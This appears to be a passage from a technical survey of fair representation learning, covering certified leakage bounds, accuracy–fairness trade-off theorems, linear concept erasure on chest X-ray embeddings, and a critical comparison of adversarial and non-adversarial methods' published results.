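The determinant corrects for stretching. For example, a flow that doubles a single number spreads the same probability over twice the distance, which halves the density. Once both densities are known, one can calculate Δ, the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z. By the identity in the first section, no adversary can have a balanced accuracy above (1 + Δ)/2.

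The method can hide S even though each flow is injective, because the encoder uses S to choose the flow, so two different people can have the same Z if they belong to different groups. Training minimises the KL divergence between the groups' distributions of Z in both directions. This brings the distributions together because Δ² is at most a quarter of the sum of the two divergences.

When X has only a finite set of values, the best invertible encoders come from sorting each group's values by probability and matching them in order. For example, if three kinds of record have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in one group and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the other, Δ is 0.3, and this matching reduces it to zero. But if the first kind of record usually belongs to people with high incomes and the third to people with low incomes, the code they share no longer predicts income well. Balunović and colleagues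 therefore also match records within each predicted class of Y, and choose at random between the two matchings to trade accuracy against fairness.

The method assumes that the densities of X in both groups are known, but in practice they have to be estimated. If each estimate is within ε/2 of the truth in total variation distance, the true Δ is at most ε larger than the calculated one, but Balunović and colleagues say that ε itself is often impossible to compute. The guarantee therefore holds exactly for the estimated distributions, but for real people it depends on the estimation error. On Adult, the calculated limit on an adversary's accuracy was 61.1%, and a trained adversary reached 59.6% on real data. This agreement is encouraging, but it again depends on which adversary they trained.

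On Adult, accuracy for Y was modestly lower, at 84.4% compared with about 86% for the three adversarial methods. On Heritage Health, the method reduced one classifier's parity gap from 0.39 to 0.08 and its accuracy by 3.9%. Two practical requirements may matter more than the lost accuracy. The encoder must be given S for every new person, and the method needs good density estimates, which are difficult to get for data with many dimensions. Balunović and colleagues dropped uninformative columns from their datasets to make the estimation easier.

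### A guarantee from a finite set of outputs

FARE, a method by Jovanović and colleagues, requires no density estimates. It restricts the encoder to k possible outputs, or cells, so anyone can estimate how often each group falls into each cell by counting people. The encoder is a decision tree, which divides people by a series of questions about their attributes, and everyone who reaches the same leaf receives the same Z. The training algorithm selects questions that separate the values of Y while keeping the groups mixed within each leaf.

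With k cells, the best adversary's balanced accuracy is

Σᵢ p(zᵢ) × max[ P(S = 0 | zᵢ) / 2P(S = 0), P(S = 1 | zᵢ) / 2P(S = 1) ].

FARE calculates an upper limit on this sum in three steps, each with a small allowance for error:

1. Use the training data to bound the size of each group in the population.
2. Use separate validation data to bound each group's share of every cell, with exact confidence intervals for proportions.
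3. Use test data to bound the average over cells, since the true frequency of each cell is also unknown.

If the final limit is B and the three allowances add up to 5%, then with 95% confidence, every classifier trained on Z has a parity gap of at most 2B − 1.

In the running example, the certificate depends heavily on the sample size. Suppose the groups are known to be equal in size and Z has two cells, each with 70% of its members from a different group. The true worst-case gap is 0.4. If the validation data contain 1,000 people in each cell, a one-sided 99% upper limit on the 70% share is about 73%, which gives a certificate of about 0.47. With 100 people in each cell, the limit is about 80% and the certificate rises to 0.60. More cells preserve more information about X but leave fewer people in each, which loosens the certificate.

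The guarantee assumes that the data are independent samples from the population where people will use Z, but it assumes nothing about the shape of that population's distribution or about the downstream classifier. Earlier guarantees were weaker in one of these respects. For example, McNamara et al. and Madras et al. derived valid bounds that depend on an optimal adversary nobody can compute.

Jovanović and colleagues trained a classifier on one representation of the Heritage Health data. It had an accuracy of 79.3% and a parity gap of 26.2%, with a certified upper bound of 39.1% on the gap. They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the first, so a data owner who measured only that one would have underestimated the risk, but all stayed below 39.1%.

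The restriction to a finite set of outputs lowers the best achievable accuracy by up to 1.5 percentage points. Certificates can also be much looser than the measured gaps, especially when other people use Z for new tasks. On one new task, representations with measured gaps of no more than 0.05 had a certificate of 0.57. Data owners with large datasets benefit most, and certificates were tighter for US-wide census data than for California alone.

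### A confidence bound from a trained adversary

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* presents a framework called FRG, which lets users choose the largest acceptable parity gap, ε, and the acceptable probability of exceeding it, δ. FRG trains an ordinary neural encoder on 90% of the training data, with a penalty based on an adversary's estimated gap. It then freezes the encoder, trains an adversary on the same 90%, and measures that adversary's parity gap on the remaining 10%. If the upper end of a confidence interval for the gap is at most ε, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It does not test a second encoder on the same held-out data, because with repeated attempts an encoder would eventually pass by luck.

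Suppose the adversary's measured gap is 0.05, with about 1,000 held-out people in each group and positive predictions for about half of them. With δ = 0.1, the upper limit is about 0.09, so the encoder passes if ε is 0.10 but fails if ε is 0.08. This calculation uses Student's t-test, which assumes the samples are large enough for their averages to be approximately normal. Hoeffding's inequality avoids that assumption, but the researchers found its limits too conservative to be useful.

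The more serious assumption is that the adversary is optimal. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error in the held-out data, but not for the possibility of a stronger adversary than the one trained. FRG defines an optimal adversary as one with the largest parity gap, and the paper proves that this gap equals |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S), where Ŷ is the adversary's prediction. In the experiments, however, the researchers trained an adversary to predict S by ordinary gradient methods and found this sufficient. When the groups are unequal in size, such an adversary may predict the larger group for everyone, as in Madras and colleagues' example. Its parity gap would then be zero, and an encoder that leaks S could pass the test.

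The researchers tested FRG on Adult, Heritage Health and census data from California, training on 20 random samples for each setting with δ = 0.1. The gap stayed within ε in at least 90% of runs, and FRG returned an encoder in at least 90% of runs. Most of the six other methods exceeded ε more often, particularly when the downstream task was to predict S. Twenty runs are too few to verify a 10% failure rate, since even a method that never failed in 20 runs could have a true failure rate of almost 14% at 95% confidence.

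FARE also reliably kept the gap within ε, but its certificates were often several times larger than ε, and its representations tended to predict Y less well. FRG's tighter limits come partly from assuming its trained adversary is the worst case, whereas FARE bounds the worst case by counting.

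## How much accuracy must be given up?

An encoder that hides S usually predicts Y less accurately, and the measured drop in accuracy combines two losses. If Y and S are related, every method that makes Z independent of S must discard some information about Y. The rest of the loss comes from the method itself, for example from unstable training or a loose bound, and a better method could avoid it.

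### The loss that unequal base rates force

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a lower bound on the unavoidable loss of accuracy. The bound depends on the base rates, the shares of each group with Y = 1. Let p₁ and p₀ be the base rates of the groups with S = 1 and S = 0, r₁ and r₀ the rates at which a classifier gives them positive decisions, and e₁ and e₀ its error rates on them.

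1. If 30% of a group would repay a loan and the classifier approves 20%, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. In general, e₁ ≥ |p₁ − r₁| and e₀ ≥ |p₀ − r₀|.
2. The direct distance from p₁ to p₀ is never longer than a route through r₁ and r₀, so |p₁ − p₀| ≤ |p₁ − r₁| + |r₁ − r₀| + |r₀ − p₀|.
3. Putting the error rates from step 1 into step 2 and rearranging gives

e₁ + e₀ ≥ |p₁ − p₀| − |r₁ − r₀|.

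The last term is the demographic parity gap. The proof does not rely on an encoder, adversary or penalty, so it covers every method, including a classifier that takes X directly as input.

In Zhao and Gordon's version of the Adult dataset, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than $50,000, a difference of 19.7 percentage points. (The slightly different rates in McNamara and colleagues' training data give the same difference.) If a classifier has no parity gap, its error rates for men and women must add up to at least 19.7%, so at least one of them is 9.85% or more.

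Someone who knew every income could reach this bound by approving all high earners and 22.2% of the women with low incomes. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 31.0%, with no errors among men and a 19.7% error rate among women. Women make up 32.7% of the dataset, so overall accuracy would be 93.6%. Rejecting some high-earning men instead would give the same sum of error rates but an overall accuracy of only 86.7%, because the bound weights both groups equally, while overall accuracy weights them by size.

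The bound is zero when the base rates are equal, as in Elazar and Goldberg's balanced tweets, or when the permitted parity gap is at least as large as the difference in base rates. In these cases the bound does not require any loss of accuracy, but X may still make some loss unavoidable, as a later example shows.

### A floor, not a forecast

Zhao and Gordon trained a network on the Adult dataset with different weights on an adversary. The last column shows their bound, calculated from each parity gap.

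| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Parity gap | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The ordinary network's error rates already add up to 0.275, more than the 0.197 that perfect parity requires, so the bound does not prove that this network must lose accuracy to reach parity. In practice, a weight of 5 removed most of the gap and lowered overall accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and hardly changed the gap. That extra loss was avoidable if the aim was parity for this classifier, though some of it may have come from reducing leakage from Z, which these figures do not measure.

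Hiding S may reduce the difference between the groups' error rates. By a second theorem of Zhao and Gordon, this difference is at most the sum of three terms: the unpredictability of Y in the two groups, the total variation distance between their representations, and the disagreement between their best decision rules. Hiding S reduces only the second term. In the experiment, the difference in error rates stayed between 0.106 and 0.116 at every weight, so the benefit was small.

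The first bound also applies to leakage, because a classifier that uses Z cannot have a parity gap larger than 2BA − 1, where BA is the best adversary's balanced accuracy. On the Adult dataset, if income can be predicted perfectly from Z, the best adversary can predict gender from Z with a balanced accuracy of at least 59.9%.

### From mutual information to the parity gap

Direct penalties limit I(Z;S), so their users need to know what a given value of I(Z;S) permits. They can work this out from a theorem in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*. Let π be the share of people with S = 1, and let V be the sum over all z of |p(z | S = 1) − p(z | S = 0)|.

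Mutual information is the average KL divergence from each group's distribution of Z to the overall distribution. The group with S = 1 is at distance (1 − π)V from the overall distribution, and the other group is at distance πV. A KL divergence is at least half the square of this kind of distance, so averaging over the groups gives

I(Z;S) ≥ ½ π(1 − π) V².

Gupta and colleagues use a slightly sharper inequality, but the difference is negligible for small gaps. They replace V with the parity gap Δ, which is valid because no classifier's gap exceeds V. On Adult, π(1 − π) is 0.22, so their theorem guarantees that every classifier's gap is at most 0.1 if I(Z;S) is no more than about 0.0011 nats (0.0016 bits).

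That requirement is about four times stricter than necessary. V is twice the total variation distance, so a classifier with gap Δ needs a V of at least 2Δ. With this correction, the bound becomes 2π(1 − π)Δ², and 0.0044 nats are enough on Adult. In the running example, where I(Z;S) is 0.119 bits, the published theorem allows a gap of up to 0.81, while the corrected version allows about 0.4, which is consistent with the true largest gap and with McNamara and colleagues' entropy bound.

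The guarantee becomes much weaker when there are many groups, because it then depends on the size of the smallest one. If the smallest group is 5% of the population, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires I(Z;S) to be below about 0.0000125 nats.

Combining this result with Zhao and Gordon's gives a lower bound on error for a given information limit. If I(Z;S) on Adult is at most 0.0044 nats, every classifier's gap is at most 0.1, so its error rates for men and women must add up to at least 0.097.

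### Independence within each label

Parity forces a loss of accuracy because it requires equal rates of positive decisions in groups with different base rates. Making Z independent of S within each value of Y does not require this. If Z is Y, for example, then p(z | s, y) = p(z | y), and a classifier can predict Y perfectly. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) therefore presents equalised odds and equal error rates as alternatives when base rates differ. The equalised-odds adversaries described earlier are designed to achieve the first of these.

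The alternative has drawbacks too, since Z may reveal S through Y and other criteria may become unattainable. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* cites a proof that when base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot satisfy equalised odds and also make its positive predictions equally reliable in both groups.

Can a useful representation satisfy both kinds of independence? Take any score computed from Z, and suppose that its average is a for people with Y = 1 and b for people with Y = 0, whatever their group. The average in a group with base rate p is then pa + (1 − p)b, so the two groups' averages differ by

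(p₁ − p₀)(a − b).

Overall independence requires this difference to be zero. If the base rates differ, a must equal b, so the average score does not depend on Y. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) points out this conflict for risk scores.

### Releasing data for one task

In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) show that a data owner can rarely release a Z that reveals Y but no other attribute an attacker might look for. Anyone who learns Y can use it to guess every attribute related to Y, and they call this the fundamental leakage of the task. They then compare an attacker who knows both Z and Y with one who knows only Y, taking the worst case over all attributes.

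The theorem measures usefulness as the factor by which Z improves the best guess of Y over always guessing the most common label. For example, if two labels are equally common and Z allows 80% accuracy, the factor is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If every input has some chance, however small, of having each label, then Z improves an attacker's guess of the worst-case attribute by at least the same factor, even though the attacker already knows Y.

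The condition about labels matters because, if X determines Y, the owner can release Y, which reveals nothing beyond the label. Stadler and colleagues consider uncertain labels more realistic, particularly when the label is subjective, such as whether a face is smiling.

However, the theorem concerns the factor by which the chance of a correct guess rises, and this factor can be large even when the disclosure is trivial. Suppose Y has two equally common values and Z is one bit, computed from X, that matches Y 99.9% of the time. Suppose also that an attribute takes a special value whenever Z and Y disagree, and one of 999 other values at random when they agree. Someone who knows only Y can guess this attribute 0.1% of the time, and someone who also has Z can guess it 0.2% of the time. The factor is 2, as the theorem requires, but the chance of a correct guess rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

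Experiments give better evidence of practical leakage. Stadler and colleagues used 13,143 face photographs and 12 attributes, and predicted each attribute in turn as the task label Y. In every task, the representation Z improved guesses of at least one other attribute by a larger factor than it improved guesses of Y. They then used gradient reversal to hide the attribute that leaked most. This reduced its leakage, but in every task Z still improved guesses of another attribute by a larger factor than guesses of Y.

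In many settings, these results rule out hiding everything except Y, but not hiding a single specified variable S, which is what both adversarial and non-adversarial methods attempt.

### Chest tubes and the imputation ceiling

For one named attribute, He and colleagues separate what Y already reveals about S from what Z adds. They score attackers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with S = 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person with S = 0, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. An attacker who knows only Y reaches

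½ + ½|p₁ − p₀|,

which they call the imputation ceiling. It contains the same difference in base rates as Zhao and Gordon's bound.

The chest X-rays come from a New Zealand hospital. Y records whether the patient has a collapsed lung, and S records whether there is a chest tube. Of the 19,237 images, 1,423 show a tube. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so the difference is 0.77 and the ceiling is 0.886.

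If Z is independent of S within each diagnosis, no attacker can exceed the ceiling, with or without access to Y. An AUROC above the ceiling therefore proves that Z contains information about S beyond what the diagnosis provides. An attacker can still score below the ceiling when Z contains such information, because it may rank patients badly across diagnoses but well within them. He and colleagues therefore also calculate a within-diagnosis AUROC, which compares only patients with the same diagnosis.

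### Why linear erasure cannot satisfy both goals

LEACE, the linear erasure formula described earlier, gives the groups with and without tubes the same average embedding. He et al. prove that when Y and S are related, the group averages cannot be equal both overall and within each diagnosis unless the embedding loses all linear signal about Y. The proof applies the calculation with a and b above to every linear score. A second version of the result replaces equal averages with full independence, so the same conflict arises for nonlinear erasure methods such as Obliviator.

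The effect on the X-rays is easy to see. Suppose that with or without a tube, patients with a collapsed lung score d points higher on average than patients without one. Far more patients in the tube group have a collapsed lung, so equal group averages are possible only if patients with tubes score 0.77d lower than others with the same diagnosis. This has two consequences:

- The offset reveals S to anyone who knows the diagnosis.
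- The difference between a treated patient with a collapsed lung and an untreated patient without one shrinks from d to 0.23d, so a linear classifier often confuses them.

He and colleagues' alternative, TC-LEACE (for task-conditional), removes only the differences within each diagnosis. Let X be the original embedding, μ and Σ its overall mean and covariance, and c_y the covariance between X and S among people with Y = y. The new map is

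r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ),

where P projects onto the directions spanned by Σ^(−1/2)c₀ and Σ^(−1/2)c₁. It removes at most two directions, compared with one for LEACE. Like LEACE, it changes the embeddings as little as its constraint allows. The custodian needs both Y and S to fit the map, but neither to apply it to new patients.

### Results on chest X-rays and faces

The table gives AUROCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays. For each attack, He and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network. They used whichever did better on validation data, except in the third row.

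| Prediction | Original embeddings | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| S from Z alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| S within diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| S within diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Y, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Y, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the embeddings passed both of the usual tests. A linear classifier fitted to the same data could not predict S at all, as LEACE guarantees, and the attack on Z alone stayed below the ceiling of 0.886. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect chest tubes with an AUROC of 0.771.

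TC-LEACE left about the same within-diagnosis leakage as LEACE but reduced the linear classifier's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. An audit of Z alone would have wrongly rated TC-LEACE as leakier (0.857 versus 0.804), because it keeps the association that the diagnosis reveals anyway. Most of LEACE's extra loss therefore came from hiding information that anyone with the diagnosis could infer.

As the theory predicts, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's performance more on treated collapsed lungs than on untreated ones. The AUROC for distinguishing patients with a treated collapsed lung from untreated patients without one fell from about 0.95 on the original embeddings to about 0.61 after LEACE. For untreated collapsed lungs, it fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

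The neural network lost only 0.021 after LEACE, so most of this loss affects users of linear models. For the same reason, neither map stops nonlinear attackers. Another published defence uses each patient's known S to subtract the average difference between the groups. This helped a neural attacker, raising its within-diagnosis AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the original embeddings, depending on the pretrained network.

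LEACE's remaining linear leakage could have come from applying the map to patients who weren't used to fit it, so He and colleagues fitted both maps on the released embeddings themselves. A linear attacker still scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The conflict between the two kinds of guardedness therefore explains at least part of the leakage. The medical evidence is limited to one hospital and one pair of attributes, and each test set contained only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung.

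He and colleagues ran a broader test on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes. They used 85 pairs of attributes as Y and S, and embeddings from four pretrained networks. After LEACE, the average within-label AUROC for S was still between 0.860 and 0.900, and 91.5% to 97.3% of the original within-label leakage remained.

TC-LEACE was useful mainly when Y and S were strongly related. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, where base rates differed by 0.226 on average, it removed about two thirds of the linear classifier's loss on comparisons between people with different values of S. In the third with the weakest association, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement did not pass the significance test that He and colleagues had fixed in advance,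 after correction for multiple tests.

Before erasing anything, a custodian can also estimate the loss in accuracy. He et al. predicted LEACE's loss on those comparisons from the base rates and the linear classifier's AUROCs within each group of S, all measured on the original embeddings. The predictions explained 92% to 96% of the variation in the measured loss across the CelebA pairs.

### Estimating the best possible curve

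Base rates alone set a minimum loss of accuracy, regardless of the input X. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) therefore distinguishes two trade-off curves. The label-space curve allows the representation Z to be computed directly from the label Y and the sensitive variable S, while the data-space curve requires Z to be computed from X.

The accuracy lost when Z is computed from X can be much larger than the label-space curve requires. Suppose Y and S are independent fair coin flips and X is their sum, which is 0, 1 or 2. The base rates are equal, so Zhao and Gordon's bound is zero and the label-space curve allows perfect accuracy with no leakage. But Y and S affect X in the same way, so any Z computed from X that is independent of S is also independent of Y. Requiring independence therefore lowers the best possible accuracy from 75%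 to 50%, whatever the training method.

On real data, the curve has to be estimated. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, do this with encoders built from kernel functions. For each λ between 0 and 1, they maximise

(1 − λ) Dep(Z, Y) − λ Dep(Z, S),

where Dep(Z, S) adds up the squared covariances between each coordinate of Z and the kernel features of S. It resembles HSIC but applies no kernel to Z, which makes the problem solvable with eigenvectors. Like the formula for the linear game described earlier, the solution is a global optimum and sets the number of dimensions of Z.

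This approach assumes that Z and the features of S are jointly close to normal. Without that assumption, Dep detects only differences in the average of Z, so it misses the dependence when Z is 0 in one group and ±1 in the other. The assumption is especially doubtful when S has two values, since a two-valued variable cannot be normal. The resulting curve may then show how much accuracy must be given up for linear guardedness instead of full independence.

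Dehdashtian and colleagues extend this method with a neural network that first extracts features from images or tables, and a version of Dep for independence within labels. On CelebA photographs and US census records, they estimated that the data-space curve for equalised odds was below the label-space curve by about 20 percentage points of accuracy where the fairness constraint was loose and about 40 where it was strict. The label-space curve for equalised odds is flat at 100%, so no one could have predicted any of this loss from base rates.

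It is less certain how far real methods fall from the curve. On face photographs from the FairFace dataset, with sex as Y and race as S, the estimated curve passed through 97.9% accuracy with an equalised-odds gap of 1.1 percentage points. An adversarial method reached 91.6% with a gap of 3.0, and an HSIC penalty reached 93.4% with a gap of 2.1. The curve may be too high, because Dehdashtian and colleagues estimated it from all the photographs and kept none for testing. It may also be too low, because, as they acknowledge, their training is not guaranteed to reach the optimum.

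A few pretrained models beat the estimated curve on FairFace. Dehdashtian and colleagues attribute this to the models' extra training data. But they define the true curve by the distribution of X, S and Y, and more training data cannot change what information X contains. A model that beats the curve using the same photographs therefore suggests that the estimate was too low.

### The shape of the curve

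*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) describes how to reach intermediate combinations of accuracy and invariance by choosing at random between existing representations. If a method is less accurate than such a mixture at the same level of invariance, it gives up more accuracy than necessary. This comparison can show that a method is suboptimal even when the best achievable tradeoff is unknown.

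*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) develops this idea for separation, another name for equalised odds. Xu measures usefulness as I(Ŷ;Y) and the violation as I(Ŷ;S | Y), the information that predictions give about S to someone who already knows Y. Suppose one classifier scores 0.30 bits for usefulness and 0.06 for violation, and another scores 0.20 and 0. Using a public coin flip to choose between them gives 0.25 and 0.03, halfway between the two. Xu proves that the best curve with such randomisation is concave, and that mixing two classifiers can get arbitrarily close to it. Because the curve is concave, each further reduction of the same size in the violation lowers usefulness by at least as much as the one before.

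By the chain rule, usefulness and violation add up to I(Ŷ;(Y,S)), the information the predictions carry about Y and S together. This total has an upper limit but is not fixed, so reducing one does not automatically increase the other. If X determines Y, a perfect classifier has maximum usefulness and no violation.

Xu also gives conditions under which the trade-off is unavoidable. If X is independent of S within each label Y, and every combination of Y and S is possible, then a classifier that satisfies separation exactly cannot be more useful than the best one that ignores S. This limits classifiers that receive S directly. An encoder that receives only X already satisfies separation under the same assumption, so it has no dependence to remove and gives up no accuracy.

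When Y and S are categorical, Xu estimates the violation from sample frequencies and penalises it without an adversary or auxiliary network. The penalty applies to one classifier's predictions, so it does not limit what a different classifier could learn from Z.

Each of these curves depends only on X, S, Y and the chosen measures of accuracy and leakage, so it is the same whether a method uses an adversary, a kernel penalty or a bound on mutual information. The minimum loss of accuracy is therefore the same for adversarial and non-adversarial methods, which can differ only in how close they come to it. Since the true curve is unknown for real data, the clearest evidence that a method gives up more accuracy than necessary is a second method that reaches the same leakage on the same data with higher accuracy.

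## Which approach does better when both are tested side by side?

Two papers report very different results for the same adversarial method. Moyer and colleagues trained the method of Xie and colleagues on the Adult dataset and could then recover gender from Z with 88.8% accuracy, which suggests that the method failed. Roy and Boddeti list 67.7% for the same method and dataset. That is about the accuracy of always guessing "male", which suggests that the method succeeded almost perfectly.

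### One method, two scores

Moyer and colleagues compared the adversarial method, the Variational Fair Autoencoder with its MMD penalty, and their own bound on mutual information. They froze each encoder and trained four new classifiers, ranging from logistic regression to a network with three hidden layers, to predict S from Z. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent on held-out people.

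| Method | Adult, S from Z | Adult, Y | German credit, S from Z | German credit, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the larger group | 67.5 | 75.2 | 72.5 | 69.5 |
| Xie and colleagues' adversary | 88.8 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 69.5 |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | 88.2 | 84.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| Moyer and colleagues' bound | 77.6 | 84.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 |

None of the three methods hid gender on Adult. If the larger group makes up a share m of the population and a classifier predicts S with accuracy a, its parity gap is at least

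(a − m) / (1 − m),

because the gap is smallest when all the errors fall in the smaller group. A bank could therefore build a decision rule with a gap of at least 0.66 from the adversarial method's representations, and at least 0.31 from those of Moyer and colleagues' own method. A perfect predictor of income would have a gap of only about 0.2.

The scores also don't separate adversarial from non-adversarial methods. The Variational Fair Autoencoder, which has no adversary, leaked almost as much information about the sensitive variable as the adversarial method did. Cerrato and colleagues later found that the same autoencoder leaked little at high fairness weights. A single score therefore describes one trained model with one set of fairness weights, and is weaker evidence about the method in general.

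Roy and Boddeti probably did not run a new experiment to get the 67.7%. The accuracies for Y that they list for this method, 74.4% on German credit and 84.4% on Adult, match Xie and colleagues' published figures to the decimal, and they mention training a new adversary only for their own method. If the 67.7% also comes from the original paper, it measures how well a logistic regression predicts gender, which was the original test. Both scores could then be correct, because a neural network may be able to predict gender from Z even if a linear classifier cannot.

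Moyer and colleagues give some support to this explanation. They could not reproduce the low leakage using the details that Xie and colleagues had published, and they say they may have accidentally built a stronger post-hoc adversary. They had the same difficulty with the Variational Fair Autoencoder, but reproduced its published leakage when they switched to logistic regression, which the original paper had used.

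Poor training may account for the rest. Moyer and colleagues report that the encoder and its adversary became stuck in local minima, where the training adversary predicted S badly but a new one predicted it easily. An earlier version of their paper showed severely distorted representations from the adversarial method, which they traced to a convergence problem. Fixing it improved the results slightly. A colleague also corrected a bug in their evaluation code. The German credit results suggest that some problem remained, because the adversarial model predicted Y no better than always guessing the larger class, and Z still revealed S.

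The encoder's inputs may also contribute to the leakage. In their published forms, the two methods that leaked most on Adult give the encoder both X and S, whereas Moyer and colleagues' method gives it only X. If training fails to remove the information that S adds, the representation can reveal more about S than X alone could.

Results on German credit are even harder to compare across papers because researchers prepare the data differently. Roy and Boddeti report 86.3% accuracy for Y with their entropy game, close to the 87% they obtained from the original data. No method in Moyer and colleagues' table exceeds 72%. S also differs between the two papers, being gender in one and age in the other. A 14-point difference on a dataset of 1,000 people is too large to attribute to the training objective alone.

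### Copied scores

Klein and Nabi still reported the lower figure for Xie and colleagues' method in 2025. They compared their focal entropy method with seven others on Adult and German credit, and with five of those on photographs of faces under different lighting. They state that every result except their own comes from earlier papers. Their table lists the adversarial method's leakage on Adult as 68%, rounded from 67.7%, and omits the 88.8% that another group had measured seven years earlier.

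Some of the copied scores also differ from the originals. For the entropy game on German credit, Klein and Nabi list 72% accuracy for Y and 80% for S, but Roy and Boddeti had published 86.3% and 72.7%. For the photographs, Klein and Nabi list 57% accuracy at predicting the lighting, but the original figure was 40.2%. Both discrepancies make the older method look worse. With the original figures, Klein and Nabi's result on German credit (80% for Y and 70% for S) is no longer clearly better, because the entropy game is about six points more accurate for Y but leaks more, with accuracy for S about three points higher.

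Some adversary scores are too low to be useful for comparing methods. Klein and Nabi report that a post-hoc adversary predicted gender on Adult with 62% accuracy after focal entropy training, and Roy and Boddeti report 65.5% for the entropy game. Always guessing "male" would score about 67.5%, and an adversary can always ignore Z and make that guess. A lower score therefore shows that the adversary was badly trained or that the test population had a different proportion of men, not that more information was removed. Both papers rank methods by such differences, a mistake that balanced accuracy would have prevented.

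### A stricter comparison on Adult and Heritage Health

*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, which presents the contrastive method described earlier, used a better design. Gupta and colleagues compared methods over a range of permitted parity gaps instead of at one setting. They trained each downstream classifier five times and reported the average accuracy as the most likely performance and the largest parity gap as the worst case. They also let downstream users rescale Z before training a classifier, which earlier tests of adversarial methods had not allowed.

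In one study on Adult and Heritage Health, the researchers' method kept more information about Y at a given parity gap than either the adversarial or the non-adversarial alternatives. The researchers attribute part of this advantage to avoiding a decoder, since a version with a conditional decoder did worse. They also found that testing fairness by predicting S from Z can make unfair representations look fair, which is one reason they measured the parity gap of downstream decisions directly.

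The work shares an author with Moyer and colleagues' paper, so the two are not fully independent. Each of the papers compared here also finds that the method it proposes does best. Researchers naturally work harder on their own method than on the ones they compare it with, and adversarial training suffers most from a lack of effort because it is so sensitive to its settings.

### Where adversaries win or tie

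An adversary outperforms MMD most clearly on the photographs of 38 people under five lighting conditions, where Y is the person's identity and S is the lighting. Roy and Boddeti compiled these results, taking all but the last row from earlier papers. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Identity (Y) | Lighting (S) from Z |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with an MMD penalty | 82 | not reported |
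| Variational Fair Autoencoder | 85 | 57 |
| Xie and colleagues' adversary | 89 | 57 |
| Entropy game | 89 | 40 |

At the same leakage, the adversarial method correctly identified the person in four more of every hundred test photographs than the autoencoder did. With 1,096 test photographs, the standard error of each accuracy is about one point, so the choice of test photographs is unlikely to explain the difference. A bigger concern is that the training set contained only 190 photographs, one of each person in each lighting condition, and there was no validation set for choosing the settings. Neither this comparison nor the one on Adult shows how much the results vary between training runs.

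In two more of Klein and Nabi's comparisons, a trained adversary does at least as well as a non-adversarial method. On the same photographs, focal entropy scored 90% for identity and 20% for lighting, compared with 86% and 20% for the kernel method of Sadeghi and colleagues, which solves the adversary's problem by formula. On CIFAR-100, where S is one of 100 classes and Y is the broader category, the results in per cent were as follows:

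| Method | Category (Y) | Class (S) from Z |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood game | 74 | 80 |
| Entropy game | 71 | 16 |
| Kernel method with an exact adversary | 80 | 16 |
| Focal entropy | 82 | 16 |

The last two methods are practically tied. An adversary could score about 16% from the category alone, so neither representation revealed much more about S than the category does. Changing the adversarial objective from the likelihood game to the entropy game cut leakage from 80% to 16%, a far larger effect than replacing the trained adversary with a formula. Testing only the likelihood game therefore gives little evidence about what the best adversarial methods can do.

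Klein and Nabi also reproduce a comparison of two methods, GVAE and ODR, by researchers who had developed neither. The figures come from a 2024 paper that introduced its own method, FADES. GVAE, a variational autoencoder, uses adversaries to keep S out of part of its representation. ODR uses no adversaries and instead pushes the parts of the representation that describe Y and S to be orthogonal. S is gender in all three datasets, and Y is whether a person is smiling (CelebA), has a high income (Adult) or is over 35 (UTKFace, a set of about 20,000 photographs).

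| Dataset | Accuracy for Y, GVAE / ODR (%) | Equalised-odds gap, GVAE / ODR | Parity gap, GVAE / ODR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 92 / 88 | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.10 |
| Adult | 85 / 79 | 0.11 / 0.26 | 0.18 / 0.16 |
| UTKFace | 82 / 74 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.21 |

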